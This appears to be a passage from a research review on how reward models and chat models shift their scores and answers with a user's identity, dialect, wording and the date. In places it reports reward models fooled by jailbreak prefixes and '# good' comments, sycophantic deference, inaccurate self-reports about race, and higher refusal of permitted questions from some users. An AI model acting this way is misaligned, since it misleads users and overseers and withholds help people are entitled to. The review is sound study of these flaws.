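These data show a change in scores but not in how replies are ranked, so they can't support Harry and colleagues' inference that a policy trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritize distressed users and one trained with Skywork would learn the reverse. The entire shift could depend only on the prompt and be the same for every reply, in which case it would not affect the ideal RLHF policy's choice among replies. DeBERTa-RM and Skywork also lowered their scores by nearly the same amount for both kinds of user, so they may have responded mostly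 to the presence of a long profile rather than to its content.

Some of the shift may be justified. The researchers designed the dilemmas so that an anxious user and a confident one should get different advice. So one generic answer can't be equally good for both, and a reward model that scores it lower for one of them may be right.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared several answers to the same question, which avoids the problem of the constant. Seven reward models scored every answer option in multiple-choice opinion surveys. Yang turned the scores into a distribution of opinions,

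$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}},$$

which stays the same if every option for a question gains the same number of points. The closer this distribution was to the answers of a demographic group, the better the model's alignment with that group.

Without any information about the user, the seven models ranked the groups in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education. Overall alignment depended much more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, a data set of conversations and preferences with detailed rater profiles, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

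Yang then added a persona to the prompt, for example by stating the user's sex or telling the model to answer as a member of some group. This hardly changed the alignment, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the persona. But averages over hundreds of questions can hide changes that cancel out. Adding a persona did change rankings in a separate test with stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, making two reward models more likely to rank the stereotype first and one less likely. Models should also take account of an instruction to answer as a particular person, so ignoring it is a different failure from relying on an irrelevant cue.

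### Identity inside the reply

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found large changes in ranking, but they put the statement of identity in the replies. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF and on comments from four Reddit forums, where they used readers' votes as a proxy for preferences. They then added short prefixes such as "I am a woman." to the replies and calculated two measures. Winrate deviation is how far the win rate is from 50% when two copies of one reply have different prefixes. Accuracy deviation is how much the model's accuracy changes when the better and the worse reply have different prefixes.

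A Llama 2 7B reward model trained on the legal advice forum scored a reply that began "I am a woman." higher than the same reply without a prefix 98.8% of the time, and higher than the same reply beginning "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. These rates don't measure the size of the preference, because a tiny difference in score is enough to decide between two otherwise identical texts. Accuracy deviation is more informative, since the prefix has to outweigh a real difference in content.

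| Prefix on the better reply | Prefix on the worse reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| "I am a woman." | None | 88% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 85% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 70% |
| None | "I am a woman." | 61% |

Accuracy hardly changed when both replies had the same prefix. Among the racial prefixes, "I am black." had the strongest effect, and adding it only to the worse reply lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. Models trained on the Reddit forums favoured replies with an identity prefix, whereas models trained on HH-RLHF, where machines wrote the replies, generally favoured replies without one.

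The training data probably caused most of this. The underlying language models had different preferences before preference training. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, they all had similar preferences. The researchers reduced the problem by making three copies of every training comparison, with randomly chosen prefixes and the original label. This substantially reduced accuracy deviation with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Training with racial prefixes also somewhat reduced the effect of gender prefixes.

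If an answer starts with "I am a woman.", a reader would take the sentence to describe the person answering, not the person asking. Kumar and colleagues use the prefixes as stand-ins for identity information that might appear elsewhere in a conversation, but they didn't test information placed elsewhere.

### Dialect

People also reveal something about themselves through the way they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used rules to translate 1,843 comparisons into it from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The RewardBench texts are mostly in what the paper calls White Mainstream English.

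Accuracy fell for all 17 models after translation, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a request for help with blood test results was the same in both versions, but the model chose a reply that advised seeing a professional when the replies were mainstream and one that eagerly offered to review the results when they were translated. Translation therefore changed how the models ranked replies, but in most pairs it changed both the request and the replies, so the drop doesn't show which of them mattered.

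Another of their tests comes close to the two-by-two design. They kept the prompt fixed and compared a reply in mainstream English with its translation into African American Language, first for prompts in African American Language and then for mainstream prompts. All 17 models favoured the mainstream reply in both cases. The average effect size was 0.57 for prompts in African American Language and 0.62 for mainstream prompts. The user's dialect therefore made little difference, and the bias was mostly against replies in African American Language.

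It is less clear whether the models ought to match the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The translations may also have contributed to the bias, as speakers in an earlier study rated the output of one translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On texts that people had written, mostly tweets, nine reward models scored the African American Language version higher and six scored the mainstream version higher. But tweets without a prompt are unlike the replies that reward models normally score, so this result doesn't show that the models are unbiased.

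### Harmless rewording

A drop of four points is hard to interpret without knowing how large a drop any rewording would cause. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and changes to the layout of answers. It mainly measured rankings, because a reward model may reasonably lower its score for a reply full of quotation marks. If both replies have the same marks, the model should still rank the better one higher.

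They tested ten leading reward models and found that accuracy dropped substantially across types and sizes, in many cases to below chance. They also trained a reward model in the standard way. The table gives its accuracy in percent and its drops in percentage points. The last column is for a version they trained to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase.

| Category | Original accuracy | Accuracy after rewriting | Drop, all rewrites | Drop, paraphrase only | Drop, all rewrites, after paraphrase training |
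|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 4.9 | 15.8 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, at least as much as translation into African American Language did on average. The models and the selection of comparisons differ, but the dialect result may partly reflect a general sensitivity to unfamiliar wording. More rankings changed than the drops in accuracy show, because some pairs that the model had ranked incorrectly will have flipped to the correct order.

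Some of the rewrites were adversarial. One added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one, and others put known jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training, in front of harmful requests. Paraphrase training reduced the drops even for kinds of rewriting that were not in the training data, but it lowered accuracy on the original test by one to six points.

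The mathematics problems in RewardBench can reward a spurious cue. Every correct solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one put it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so some of its apparent skill at mathematics had come from recognizing the box.

### Style and what reward models memorize

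Rewording tests assume that people wouldn't mind the change. That is an open question for features of style such as jargon, so one has to compare the model's choices with people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) builds pairs for this comparison by having a language model rewrite replies to change one feature. To test vagueness, for example, it asks the language model for a version that touches on many aspects without detail, and then for a concrete version of about the same length that goes deeper into one aspect, so that a preference for the vague version would be hard to explain by length. For jargon, it asks for a version in plain words that a non-expert could follow.

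Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, compared reward models with people in another way, using PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of users, so that each comparison was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. Their measure of memorization is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{in training}] - \mathbb{E}[p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{held out}].$$

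A high value means the model predicts a choice well only after seeing it. The researchers then looked for features of the comparisons that correlated with high or low values.

On unseen comparisons, the reward models relied too much on length and complexity. They predicted people's choices well when people preferred the longer reply, but had to memorize many of the cases in which people preferred the shorter one. They also readily favoured replies that did what the user asked, and had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal. People evidently make more exceptions to these patterns than the models do. Most features related to sycophancy had little effect, but the models did poorly when people chose a reply that adopted the user's framing without question.

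In PRISM, where the replies came from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote each reply was one of the strongest predictors of the reward model's success. Nobody gave the reward model this information, so it must have picked up on differences in style. It did especially badly on unseen comparisons in which a person had chosen a reply from a generally less popular model. A reward model that recognizes the writer's style can score well without judging the reply itself, because better language models write better replies on average.

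The second wave of raters in Community Alignment is closer to the imagined December batch. The organizers recruited it to include more people with less formal education. The reward models predicted these raters' choices much less accurately when the raters were held out of training, though they did not differ from the others in English proficiency or topics discussed. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as memorization of a trait of the raters, which the models could detect only through the raters' prompts and preferences.

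The result fits better with memorization of individual choices than with a learned rule about the second wave. The researchers held out whole users, so other raters from that wave usually remained in the training data. A model that had learned the wave's overall preferences should have predicted its held-out members better, not worse. The result does show that a recruitment decision can change preference data enough to affect a reward model, even when the raters write about the same subjects as everyone else.

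## Tests that change who is asking

A researcher can test whether a finished chat model responds to a user's identity by asking it the same question and changing only the information it is given about the user. People want models to adapt to the user in some ways, so the most informative tests use tasks where the right answer is the same for everyone, such as answering an exam question or assigning a grade.

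### People the model recognizes

The non-profit research lab Transluce published a detailed test of recent models in August 2026. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues made use of the fact that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shows the model the e-mail address of the user's account. They changed the address, the name of the working folder and a memory file containing the user's name and employer or occupation. The tasks and the date stayed the same. The 280 identities formed four groups of 70:

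- famous people in AI, including 23 safety or alignment researchers,
- invented people with the same employers but ordinary names,
- famous people outside AI, such as actors and footballers,
- invented members of the US public, who served as the baseline.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people.

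Claude did four tasks, none of which was about the user. It chose an action in a dilemma, such as whether to give a starving stranger a food voucher meant for enrolled families, and then said how confident it was that it would really act that way. It estimated its chance of solving problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It graded exchanges between a user and an assistant from 1 to 10. It also answered borderline requests, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes, and another model, which did not see the user's identity, judged whether Claude refused, helped or showed suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the exchanges and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three tasks, with about 100 items per task.

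When the person asking was a famous AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own behaviour than with the general public, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points in the dilemmas and 10 points on borderline requests. Refusal rates hardly changed. The invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Celebrities outside AI had almost no effect on confidence, so fame alone does not explain the result.

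These averages are statistically clear but small. The researchers also chose models and tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Several pilot tasks with more clear-cut answers showed no effect, including one where Claude judged whether a transcript contained reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task).

A few names produced much larger shifts. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among the general public. Claude also reasoned 25 points more often and was suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often. When the user was identified as the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of language models, suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers ranked in the top five places among the 280 identities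 and in eight of the top ten. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results describe how models react to a name and imply nothing about the person.

The shifts in suspicion are less certain than those in confidence. The 7.3-point drop is only about 2.5 standard deviations by the study's noise estimates, which is not extreme in a list of 280 people. It is also the average of an 11-point drop with Askell's published address and a 3.3-point drop with an address the researchers constructed.

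### Other models, and what their reasoning mentions

The researchers then compared Askell with invented users on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek models. This time a system prompt stated who the user was. Of the 24 models, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users with Gmail addresses, and 21 gave lower grades to quoted exchanges. After correction for multiple tests, 16 of the drops in confidence and 13 of the drops in grades remained significant, and no model shifted significantly the other way. Newer models did not consistently shift more or less than older ones.

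Running all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, lowered confidence by a similar average of 1.4 to 1.6 points. Identities linked to AI safety again took eight of the top ten places, but the individuals were different. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI alignment, came first, and Askell came 45th. Angel Diaz, an invented person with an address at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, came second.

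Reading the models' reasoning would rarely expose any of this. In the Claude runs that the researchers checked, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%) and the possibility of a test in 213 (1.5%), although the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning. But in the runs with Askell, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user 64% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 63%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3%.

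Reasoning about the user doesn't seem to be the main cause either. With reasoning switched off, the drop in Sonnet 5's confidence for famous AI people was still at least 80% of its original size. Reasoning made more difference when the user was an unknown person whose job was testing Claude for misaligned behaviour. Confidence then fell by 3.8 points with reasoning and 1.7 without.

Little of this could count as useful personalization. Claude's chance of solving a problem should be the same whoever asks, so two different estimates can't both be right. The lower one may well be more accurate, in which case ordinary users get the less accurate estimate. Giving a known safety researcher's borderline request a little more trust is easier to defend, although a name in a memory file doesn't prove who is asking.

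The grading result matters for preference learning when a language model judges the replies. Most of the effect was a general lowering of grades, which would cancel out when replies are compared, but 28 of the 100 quoted exchanges also moved significantly up or down the ranking. Asking Claude to be objective narrowed the gap in grades, and three of four detailed scoring guides closed it.

Zhong and colleagues do not know the cause, but they believe the behaviour is almost certainly an unintended result of training. They tested only finished models, so they can't say which stage of training produced it. Preference data could teach the effect directly only if it contained many comparisons linked to these researchers' names, which seems unlikely. More plausibly, models learned from pretraining text to associate the names with discussions of AI safety, and later training made them more hesitant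 in such discussions. The high rank of the invented Redwood employee fits this explanation, but the same identity ranked only 37th on Claude.

### Identity inferred from a conversation

Users' conversations can reveal their age, sex or background. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether these cues change models' answers. They used 8,011 real chats from PRISM, whose 1,396 participants had given their demographic details. They placed each chat before the same new questions and compared the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to different groups. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The right answers did not depend on the user's identity, and a doctor had confirmed this for the medical symptoms.

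In some of these areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible for a benefit. They recommended medical attention less often to older users than to younger ones with the same symptoms. To questions about political facts, they gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black and older users.

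The differences were mostly small. The largest average gap in salary was just over $400. For gender and ethnicity, yes-or-no answers shifted by an average of about 0.1 log-odds or less. A shift of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when both answers are equally likely. With thousands of chats, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, and about one question in 20 would reach significance by chance. For medicine and law, the researchers had also picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

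The study can't show that writing style caused the differences. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have stated their identity outright. Different groups may also have discussed different subjects, and a chat about religion could affect the next answer whoever wrote it. The researchers controlled for the broad type of conversation but not its topic.

Personalization is a weak justification for these differences because the questions were chosen to have the same answer for everyone. The study tested only finished models, so it doesn't link the differences to preference training. Kearney and colleagues suggest that future work compare models with different amounts of safety fine-tuning.

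### Education, English and country

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography stating the user's background before multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in an experiment that varied the user's education and country. The two biographies from each country had the same hobbies and very similar language.

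| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
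| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

Claude 3 Opus lost 26 points on science questions for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Every biography lowered Llama 3's science score, and the drop was larger for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. But on TruthfulQA, three of the four biographies significantly raised Llama 3's accuracy.

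With another set of biographies, all three models did worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native English speakers. In a third experiment, the researchers adapted real biographies of PhD students and changed the name and country. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well for American, Iranian and Chinese users. Claude did worse for Iranian users, but on TruthfulQA it did better for Chinese users than with no biography.

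Refusals explain part of Claude's drop, because they did not count as correct answers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography. The other two models refused less than 2% in both cases. In an example from Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, Claude declined a question about nuclear bombs from a less educated Russian user but answered it correctly for a highly educated user.

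The researchers also found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of the responses they analysed from Claude to less educated users. Some of the quoted examples are in mock broken English, as if the person in the biography were speaking. Each prompt was a biography followed by a question, and the system instruction did not say what the biography was for, so Claude may sometimes have treated it as a role to play. That would still be a serious flaw in a product that stores facts about its users, but it is different from adapting an answer to the user.

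A less educated user may benefit from a simpler explanation, but here the model only had to pick one of the listed options, so adapting to the user can't justify a wrong answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that RLHF contributed because raters without expertise may reward answers that match what they already believe. They also mention biases in the training data as a possible cause, but they tested neither explanation.

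### Salary advice

A model's answers can vary more when a question has no single right answer. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) first had models answer exam questions as a man, a woman, or a member of an ethnic or migrant group. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas showed a significant difference. In a second test, a user gave an answer and asked whether it was correct. Where the user's sex made a significant difference, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong.

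The largest differences appeared when a user asked what salary to request for a specialist job in Denver. The researchers compared personas by sex, ethnicity and type of migrant in four models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus). Of 400 comparisons, 111 showed significant differences, while about 20 would be expected by chance. In some cases the models suggested much lower salaries for women than for men, and they generally suggested more for "expatriates" than for "refugees". The researchers then made a deliberately extreme comparison by combining the traits with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases.

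The user asked what to request first. Advising a refugee to request less would help keep that person's pay low, even if the adviser expects a refugee to have less bargaining power and so receive a lower final offer. There is even less reason for the advice to depend on sex.

The direction of the bias also depends on the model and on how it learns the user's identity. In the experiment with PRISM chats, Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Sorokovikova and colleagues suspect that faulty alignment training makes models more agreeable towards groups that usually face stereotypes, but they did not compare training stages.

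### Recommendations and the case for adapting

A user's identity can matter to them when they choose where to live or study. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots about 120,000 invented requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others hinted at it through a racially associated dialect or a reference such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers used US government data to calculate the average share of the user's racial group in the recommended places.

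Stating a race other than white raised this share considerably. References to associated organizations or activities had a smaller but consistently significant effect, and dialect had little or none. The researchers also asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. For Black users, the neighbourhoods recommended by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 36.5% Black residents when it said race had influenced them and 17.1% when it said race had not, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no hint of race. The denials were therefore often wrong, but not necessarily deliberate, since a model may be unable to report accurately what influenced its earlier answer.

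The requests that revealed nothing about race provide the best argument for adapting to users. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, because the default already suited them. Other users had to disclose their race to get recommendations that fitted them equally well. A model that ignored identity would therefore still favour some users. A student who says "keep in mind, I am Black" also gives the model a reason to mention historically Black universities.

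The argument is weaker when the model guesses the user's race. People of any race can volunteer for the same organization, and the user may not want race to affect the answer. The United States also has a long history of steering minorities away from certain neighbourhoods. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that models should adapt to identity when users want them to, start from neutral assumptions otherwise, and always disclose when identity has influenced the answer. This advice is hard to apply because a request doesn't always show what the user wants, and the study's results show that the usual default is not neutral.

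Personalization can be poor even when users want it. When Black users stated their race, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities tested, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study did not examine which training stage produced these patterns.

### Should a model defer to an educated user?

A user's expertise is another reason for a model to adapt, because an expert's objection is better evidence of a mistake than a novice's. A small forum experiment from August 2026, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, tested the effect of perceived education on 1,000 school mathematics problems. After the model answered correctly, the user confidently insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. The experiment altered the model's internal activations along a direction that represents its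 estimate of the user's education, rather than describing that education in words. In a follow-up, the model started with a wrong answer and the user corrected it.

| Model's internal picture of the user | Accepts a wrong correction | Accepts a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62% | 86% |
| Educated | 97% | 99.5% |
| Uneducated | 39% | 64% |

An equally large change to the activations in a random direction had almost no effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result. The experiment used only Llama-2-13b-chat, an old model that already gave in easily. Changing activations directly may also have a stronger effect than anything a user would normally write.

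One reader defended the behaviour, arguing that a coding assistant should defer to a good programmer and hold its position against a beginner. The author agreed that a user's competence could affect how readily a model rechecks its work, but said the result of that check should determine the answer. In the experiment, the model's replies were shortest in the condition where it gave in most, which suggests that it did not recheck the sum.

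The table supports the author's reply. When the model treated the user as educated, it accepted valid and invalid corrections almost equally often, so its agreement was almost no evidence of which answer was right. When it treated the user as uneducated, it rejected over a third of valid corrections. A sum is easy to check, so in neither case did the model make good use of information about the user. Deference would be easier to defend on a question that the user could check and the model couldn't.

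Another informal forum experiment in 2026 suggests that newer models are selective in how they use what they infer about the user. It tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 on a small number of prompts. After conversations that hinted at very different social backgrounds, Gemini estimated one user's income at $800,000 or more and the other's at about $85,000, yet its salary advice differed by only about 2%. But when the request was for books, a cheerful message with an emoji tended to bring romance novels, and a blunt one science fiction and thrillers. The experimenter guesses that later training limits the influence of identity where it would look like discrimination but allows it in matters of taste. The experiment did not compare models before and after that training, and an emoji can suggest a taste for light reading whatever the user's sex.

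Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who's Asking?* that models should answer factual questions truthfully regardless of what they know about the user. Under this principle, models can still adapt their wording and use a user's details when they are part of the question. For example, a safe drug dose may depend on age, but the answer should be the same for anyone who gives that age. The user's identity should not change the grade for a fixed piece of text or the answer to a science question, because neither depends on who is asking.

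### Evidence about preference training

None of these studies of users tested the same model before and after preference training. The closest comparison is *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which studied how 29 models evaluated job candidates across 177 occupations. Pretrained models showed small demographic effects, while versions fine-tuned to follow instructions and human preferences were far more sensitive to candidates' identities. The study compared versions with the same architecture, so it is good evidence that training after pretraining increased the effect. However, it does not separate preference training from fine-tuning on demonstrations, and a model may treat a candidate it is evaluating differently from a user who asks for help.

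Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured the effect of personal information that a model receives during use. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited unwarranted agreement, such as approval of a false claim. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised the rate, even when the persona was not the user's. Long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore comes from personal context in general, not from a match with the user.

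The weak preference for agreement found in human preference data doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. Comparisons could teach a model a mild habit of agreeing, which personal details in the prompt could then strengthen. The model could also learn from ordinary text that people tend to agree more in personal conversations. Running the same profiles on OLMo's checkpoints would help separate these explanations.

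## Tests that change the date, the wording or the format

The date is easier to test than a user's identity because a researcher only has to change one line of the prompt. Many deployed models receive the date in their prompt, often without the user's knowledge. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave the correct date when asked through OpenAI's API, although Willison had not supplied it. The model did so again, in French, after Willison added a system prompt telling it to speak French, so a developer's instructions do not replace the hidden ones.

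Open models can receive the date in the same way. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default chat templates of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS insert it. Qwen3's template does not, but the model still had the date when the researchers used it through OpenRouter, a service that hosts many models, so the provider must have added it.

A hidden prompt can also specify how detailed replies should be. A leaked copy of GPT-5's hidden prompt, which Willison thinks is probably accurate, set the default level of detail to 3 out of 10. If a company lowered such a number in December, replies would get shorter, and outsiders could easily attribute the change to the date.

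### The "winter break" test

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving shorter answers and sometimes explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. OpenAI replied that this was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* Some users suspected that the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December.

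A developer, Rob Lynch, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. Lynch sent the model the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May and 477 times with one that set it in December. In the results that Willison quotes, replies averaged 4,298 characters in May and 4,086 in December, a drop of 5%. A t-test comparing the two means gave a p-value below 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, so a gap this large would almost never arise if the date made no difference.

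Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because reply lengths do not follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). He ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference, according to *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023).

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average of 477 replies is close to normally distributed even when the individual lengths are not, unless a few replies are extremely long. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so the gap is about a third of that. The usual alternative, a rank test, measures how often a random May reply is longer than a random December one. With this many replies, it would normally detect such a gap too, though it might not if a few very long May replies had produced the whole difference. A smaller sample could also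 explain the null result, since with 100 replies per month a t-test would miss a real gap of this size about a third of the time. Van der Watt's account does not give Arawjo's sample size, so it does not settle the disagreement.

Even an undisputed p-value would have supported only a narrow conclusion. All 954 replies answered the same request, so the experiment measured the effect very precisely for one prompt and gave no information about others. It also compared only two versions of the system prompt, and almost any small edit to a prompt can change the average length of the replies. To show that December matters, a tester would need many different requests and several dates in each month. Average reply lengths would have to differ more between December and May dates than among the May dates themselves.

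Nobody showed that preference training was the cause. Lynch tested only a finished model, and the popular explanation was pretraining text. The complaints are even harder to interpret, because OpenAI could have changed the model or its hidden prompt around the time the season changed.

### A full year of dates

In a much larger test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open models six standard benchmarks, changing only the date in the system prompt, for every day of 2024. None of the questions depended on the date. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by an average of 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 4.8 on programming problems and 7.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest gap was 14.4 points, for GPT-OSS 120B on GSM8K.

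These gaps are between the extremes of a whole year, so they are larger than the difference between two ordinary days. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the standard deviation across dates was only about half a point. Rewording the system prompt produced the same amount of variation, and changing the hardware or the number of questions processed at once produced slightly less.

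The date may have had little effect on the mathematics results. The models wrote out their solutions using their default sampling settings, which normally involve some randomness. The researchers fixed the random seed, which makes a run repeatable, but a new date slightly changes the probabilities and can change the rest of a solution, much as a new seed would. All but one of the reported GSM8K gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that each score is based on about 132 problems rather than the full 1,319. If a model had a 90% chance of solving each of 132 problems, luck alone would put its best and worst days of a year about 15 points apart. Real models are more consistent than that, but repeating the test with different seeds and a fixed date would have shown how much of the gap was due to luck.

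The multiple-choice results avoid this problem because the researchers read the answers directly from the model's probabilities. The date mostly changed low-confidence answers. Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence was 42% for the MMLU answers that changed with the date and 84% for those that did not.

No date reliably raised or lowered scores. If a model had learned a general rule about a season, a given date should push its scores in the same direction on different tests. This happened on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. Some models' scores drifted up or down over the year on a particular test, but in no common direction. The study found no evidence that accuracy drops in winter. It did not measure the length or tone of answers, so it could have missed a learned rule such as writing shorter answers in December.

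The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 during one week in December 2025, letting OpenAI insert the date. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers had to wait for the real date to change, so they could not rule out other changes on OpenAI's servers.

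### Dates that should matter and dates that should not

A model that ignored every date would pass these tests but still be a poor assistant, because some answers depend on the date. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which the date is part of the question. A model should assign a higher probability to "Barack Obama" as the answer to "who was the president of the USA?" when the question begins "In 2011" than when it begins "In 1998". The researchers ran such comparisons on 2,003 facts with 18 models.

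The five best models preferred the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons. The most consistent model, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts. This standard is very strict because each fact involved roughly 270 comparisons. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each comparison would get every one right for only about 7% of facts, though the models tested made errors far more often than that.

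After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 70B was perfect on 9.2 times as many facts as before. Later training can therefore improve a model's use of a relevant date, but this comparison does not separate the effects of preference training from those of fine-tuning on demonstrations.

It is less clear whether a date should matter when a model ranks search results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four open models choose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then added false publication dates, 1980 to the chosen passage and 2025 to the other, and asked the models to choose again. The models switched to the passage dated 2025 in 9% (Qwen2.5-72B) to 25% (Llama 3 8B) of cases.

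Some of these switches may have nothing to do with recency. The newer date always went to the passage that had lost, so a model that switched only because text had been added would also have appeared to favour new content. The same problem affects a second experiment with seven models, in which the top-ranked passage of 100 received the oldest date and the bottom one the newest, so any reshuffling would make the top results newer on average. Repeating both experiments with the dates reversed would have separated a preference for recency from the effect of adding text. A preference for recent passages can also be sensible, for example when someone asks about a medical treatment. Fang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this preference from pretraining data, but they did not test the idea.

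*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by swapping a date that should not matter between two texts. Models received an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each with the time of its last edit and a supposed download date. In one pair, the older version listed the hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. The question asked for Harris's team on 16 July 2025, after the newer edit. One version was marked as downloaded on 16 July and the other on 17 July, but the answer should be the Bruins whichever way those dates are assigned.

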